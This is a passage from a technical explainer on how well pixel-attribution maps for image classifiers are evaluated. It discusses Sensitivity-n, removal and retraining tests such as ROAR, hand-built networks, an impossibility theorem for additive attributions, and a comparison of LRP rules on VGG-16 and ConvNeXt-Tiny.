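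XRAI segments the image without using the network, so the neat outlines in its maps are copied from the photograph. This probably explains part of the gain on ImageNet, where the segments often coincide with objects, and the loss on retinal images, where lesions are small. A fixed grid of squares would be cruder, but its boundaries wouldn't depend on the picture.

The map should never be multiplied by the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed integrated gradients this way, scaling the pixels of the original image by their attributions. A uniform map would look exactly like the photograph. If the map already contains the input factor, each pixel's brightness is counted twice. With a black baseline and equal averaged derivatives, a pixel of brightness 0.2 would appear 4% as bright as a white one, instead of 20%. Placing the map beside the photograph avoids both problems.

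| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the input factor | Removes the copy caused by the multiplication, and pixels in the baseline colour can appear | Additivity |
| Average black and white baselines | Dark and light objects can both appear | Twice the computation, and mid-grey pixels may get little |
| Blurred baseline | No single blind colour | Uniform areas fade |
| Uniform noise baseline | Doesn't favour fine detail | Needs many draws |
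| Most distant baseline | No pixel matches its baseline | The baseline contains the photograph, and signs jump at mid-grey |
| Expected gradients | Compares the picture with real images | Slow convergence, and may overrate the background |
| Blur IG | No baseline colour to choose | Symmetry, and a bias towards edges |
| Guided IG | Less noise outside the object | Linearity and parallel computation, and can distort the shares of interchangeable inputs |
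| Normalise the baseline like the photograph | The encoding no longer affects integrated gradients | None |
| Explain a difference between logits | Structure relevant to both classes cancels | Explains only one pair of classes |
| Remove the biases | Integrated gradients in one backward pass | Retraining and some accuracy, with no reduction in copying |
| Add up signed values over regions | Noise cancels and additivity survives | Fine detail, and segment outlines that come from the photograph |

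## Whether additive maps predict the effect of removing pixels

Additivity requires the values in a map to sum to the drop in score when every pixel is set to its baseline value. It doesn't determine how much the score drops when only some pixels are changed. If an additive map of a dog photograph gives the ears 30% of the score, painting over the ears won't necessarily lower the score by about 30%.

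### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this expectation into a property that they call Sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set of n pixels, the values in the set add up to the fall in the score when all n pixels return to the baseline:

sum of the values in the set = S(x) − S(x with the set at its baseline)

If n is the total number of pixels, this is additivity. If n is 1, each value must equal the fall from removing that pixel alone, which is how Occlusion-1 defines its values. In the saturating example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), these two requirements conflict:

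| Removed | Actual fall in the score | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT correctly predict the effect of removing both pixels but not of removing either one alone, while Occlusion-1 predicts only the single-pixel effects correctly. No map can predict all of these effects, because Sensitivity-1 requires both values to be 0 and Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1.

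Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for gradient × input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1. These methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case they all give the same map. Intuitively, a map has too few values to capture the effect of removing every possible set of pixels. Ten pixels have ten values but form 1,023 non-empty sets, and removing each set has its own effect on the score.

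The result is about the five methods jointly, and a single method can satisfy the property in some non-linear models. For ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 at (3, 1), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. Removing either pixel lowers the score by exactly its attribution, and removing both lowers it by the sum. Gradient × input gives 3 to x1, which is too much. In the saturating example, no map can satisfy the property because the effect of removing one pixel depends on whether the other is still there.

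### How closely the sums follow the score

Since real networks are not linear, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfies the property. For each image and value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the sum of the values in a set and the change in the score when those pixels were removed. They averaged this correlation over about a thousand samples per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The image networks ranged from small MNIST classifiers with four different activation functions to Inception V3, and two other models classified film reviews.

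Occlusion-1 was best at identifying the few most important pixels, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which capture more of the joint effects. In one text model, a very shallow network, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, so each word contributed almost independently of the rest.

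The result for Inception V3 is the most relevant to photographs. On that network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect.

The correlation doesn't measure whether a map's attributions sum to the correct total, as additivity requires. Adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution raises the sum for every set of n pixels by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same. Doubling every attribution doesn't change it either. A map can therefore score well with a completely wrong total, or badly with a correct one.

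### Removing pixels in order

A more common test uses only the ranking of the pixels. The tester removes pixels once from the highest value down and once from the lowest up, as in Miglani and colleagues' comparison of early and late gradients. A larger area between the two score curves means a better ranking. These curves can't show whether a region's share should have been 3% or 30%, because any rescaling that keeps the order gives the same curves.

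Even when removing pixels is only a test of rankings, the result depends on how many are removed. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 lowered the score faster at first than removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients. After about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking had lowered the score more, probably because it highlights empty space, where removing one pixel has little effect while its neighbours are intact, but removing many has a large effect.

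A more basic objection is that a photograph with thousands of missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. If the score drops sharply, the missing pixels may have been important, or the damage itself may have confused the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on a ResNet-50 that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, so most of the original drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

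The network's score on a picture with pixels removed is a poor basis for comparing maps, because the scattered holes left by a speckled map and the solid hole left by a smooth one may disrupt the network to different degrees, even if the removed pixels are equally important. The score is still a valid measurement of how the network responds to that damaged picture.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with this. They compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If the highest-ranked pixels identify the class, the new networks should do badly. They trained more than a thousand ResNet-50 networks on three large collections of photographs, using 18 ways of ranking the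 pixels and five training runs for each setting.

They checked the idea on an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would have made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

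On the photographs, gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than the individual maps it averages. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy maps. Neither is additive, because both discard the signs and produce squared quantities. Hooker and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT or LRP, and they warn against treating integrated gradients as representative of other attribution methods.

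Smaller tests on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for integrated gradients. Khakzar and colleagues point out that the method satisfies completeness but still does poorly in ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when integrated gradients or DeepSHAP was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

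ROAR has its own limitations. It measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network that the map explains, so *GANMEX* objects that the test indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Also, if the map ranks only one of two interchangeable patches highly, the retrained network can learn to use the other, and accuracy won't fall. Hooker and colleagues accept both limitations but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. They remove pixels at several levels so that a sudden drop can reveal a redundant set.

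The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map of a handwritten digit highlights exactly the strokes, replacing them with the mean brightness leaves a dark grey digit on a black background. A new network can learn to recognize that digit, so the best map would get one of the worst results.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further weakness in ROAR on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. They processed finished maps without using the network or the data. By the data processing inequality, such processing can't add information about how the network decides, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which also appears in ROAD, a variant of the test. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from their surroundings but not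 a large solid patch. Consistent with this, smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10 brought it level with Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

ROAR is therefore weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it first appears, because the method's fine-grained maps would probably do badly on the test even if every value in them were right. But the random ranking is just as scattered, and integrated gradients did not clearly beat it.

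### Networks with weights set by hand

With both kinds of removal test, researchers have to infer what a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *AttributionLab* by building networks whose workings they know. Earlier researchers had trained networks on artificial pictures with known relevant features, but a trained network may not use all of them. In one example from the paper, a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, although the objects in the centre were also supposed to matter.

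They therefore chose the weights themselves. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. A group of ReLUs outputs 1 for one whole-number brightness and 0 for all others. Three such groups, for red, green and blue, feed a neuron that outputs 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and these counts are the logits. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network.

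Every patch pixel matters equally in this design. The correct sign of each pixel's attribution is also known, because after the softmax a pixel of the target colour raises the class's probability and a pixel of a rival colour lowers it. DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave them both positive and negative values, even when they were close together and similar in colour. A reader who used its map to predict whether removing one pixel would raise or lower the probability would often be wrong.

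Zhang and colleagues also gave the network extra channels that respond to any colour it was not designed to handle and connect randomly to the counting layers. These channels imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar pictures. If a removal test replaces a pixel with such a colour, the output changes for reasons unrelated to the pixel's importance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual removal tests are unreliable, for the same reason Hooker and colleagues gave.

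The extra channels are also a problem for path methods, since a path from black to orange passes through many colours that the design doesn't include. Even without the extra channels, the colour detector is an unusually difficult case for integrated gradients. For an orange pixel of (255, 127, 0) and a black baseline, the detector's output stays at 0 for the first 99.7% of the path and then jumps to 1. With 50 evenly spaced steps, only the last one has a non-zero gradient, and the pixel's values add up to 7.64 instead of 1, an error that checking the sum would reveal.

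Few trained networks respond to a single shade out of 16.8 million, so a method that fails this test may do better on a real classifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built networks could give a biased comparison. They use theirs only to show that a method isn't faithful for every network of a given kind, which takes just one counterexample. A theorem about additive methods shows the same thing without requiring anyone to build a particular network.

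### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who has an additive map and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed somewhat. Two models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 illustrate the difficulty:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so additivity requires an attribution of 1 for each. But f is still rising at x = 1, while g peaks at 1.5 when x = 0.5 and then falls. A slightly higher x would therefore raise f and lower g, even though their attributions are the same.

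The proof generalises this example. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the input, then changes further away so that its score at the baseline produces the required difference. When there are many features, they make the output depend on only one, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

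It follows that no test based only on such attributions can do better than guessing in the worst case. If a test detects some behaviour at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, there is a model without that behaviour in which the test gives a false alarm just as often. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because this model has the same attributions as one that has the behaviour.

The theorem covers linear methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that the model class includes functions that follow any behaviour of interest within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate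 size meet this last condition.

These assumptions limit what the theorem rules out. If the model is linear, the attributions identify its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to resetting a pixel to its baseline value, the change that Sensitivity-n measures, because the baseline lies outside the range. The theorem mostly confirms, in a strong form, that a map of shares cannot replace a sensitivity map.

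The theorem is also about the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem also occurs in simple models that aren't contrived. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope in at least a quarter of cases.

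They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each method could predict if raising the feature increased the output, and if the output was unusually responsive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer gradients to additive maps for images. They also tested only ten randomly chosen pixels per image, and a small change to one random pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much.

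Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any sizeable effect can be found with enough random alterations. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this is practical only for small groups, or for a region that changes as a unit. Measuring the effect of erasing one particular watermark takes only one extra run, although the edited picture may again be unlike the images the network was trained on.

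### A comparison of LRP rules

The theorem applies equally to all complete and linear methods, but additive maps can differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of removing pixels from actual photographs. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) compared several LRP rules on VGG-16, using 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It treated every bias as an extra input that can receive relevance. With the biases included, all the rules preserved the score to within about one part in a million.

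Two of the rules are new forms of LRP based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities as efficiently as possible. Ordinary LRP divides each neuron's relevance without using information from the layers below. Sinkhorn propagation finds the flow through the whole network that stays closest to the forward contributions while conserving relevance at every neuron. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to a score of 5. LRP sends 4 units through the first neuron, while Sinkhorn propagation sends 3.33 because it also uses the equal contributions in the lower layer. A scaled version also includes inhibiting contributions.

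The removal test blurred 16 × 16 patches in order of summed relevance, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps for the network's top two classes, computed on 50 other photographs.

| Rule | Share of score left to biases | Area between removal curves | Correlation between classes |
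|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (gradient × input here) | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| α2β1, adjusted to conserve relevance | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted αβ | 10% | 0.419 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, scaled | 40% | 0.427 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | – |

All six rules are additive when the biases are included, yet their results range from barely better than random to eight times that. The basic rule does badly because its positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. The new transport rules do no better than z⁺ and take 22 and 93 seconds per picture instead of 0.16.

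The last column shows that a map can score well on the removal test without distinguishing between classes. The z⁺-rule has one of the two best removal scores, but it ranks the pixels almost identically for both classes, as expected from the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found. Its map identifies regions that the network needs to recognise something, whichever label it outputs. Gibaru and Nyiri add that the removal test rewards maps that cover the whole object, much as ROAR favours blurry maps. They blurred the patches without retraining the network, so the objection about unfamiliar pictures applies here too.

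The ranking of the rules changed on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network in which hidden values can be negative. The z⁺-rule lost a median of 45% of the score there, at points where the network adds two negative contributions and the rule has no positive one to pass relevance to. A corrected version that falls back on the negative contributions scored 0.216. The basic rule, which had been close to random on VGG-16, also scored 0.216. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it is no longer the same as gradient × input, which scored 0.063.

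Gibaru and Nyiri's activity-weighted rule did best, with 0.249. The more active a neuron is, the more of its relevance the rule gives to positive contributions. When they kept only the rule's top 10% of pixels and blurred the rest, the network still recognised 47% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 41% for the corrected z⁺-rule. These are modest margins on fewer than 200 photographs, and the comparison doesn't include integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.
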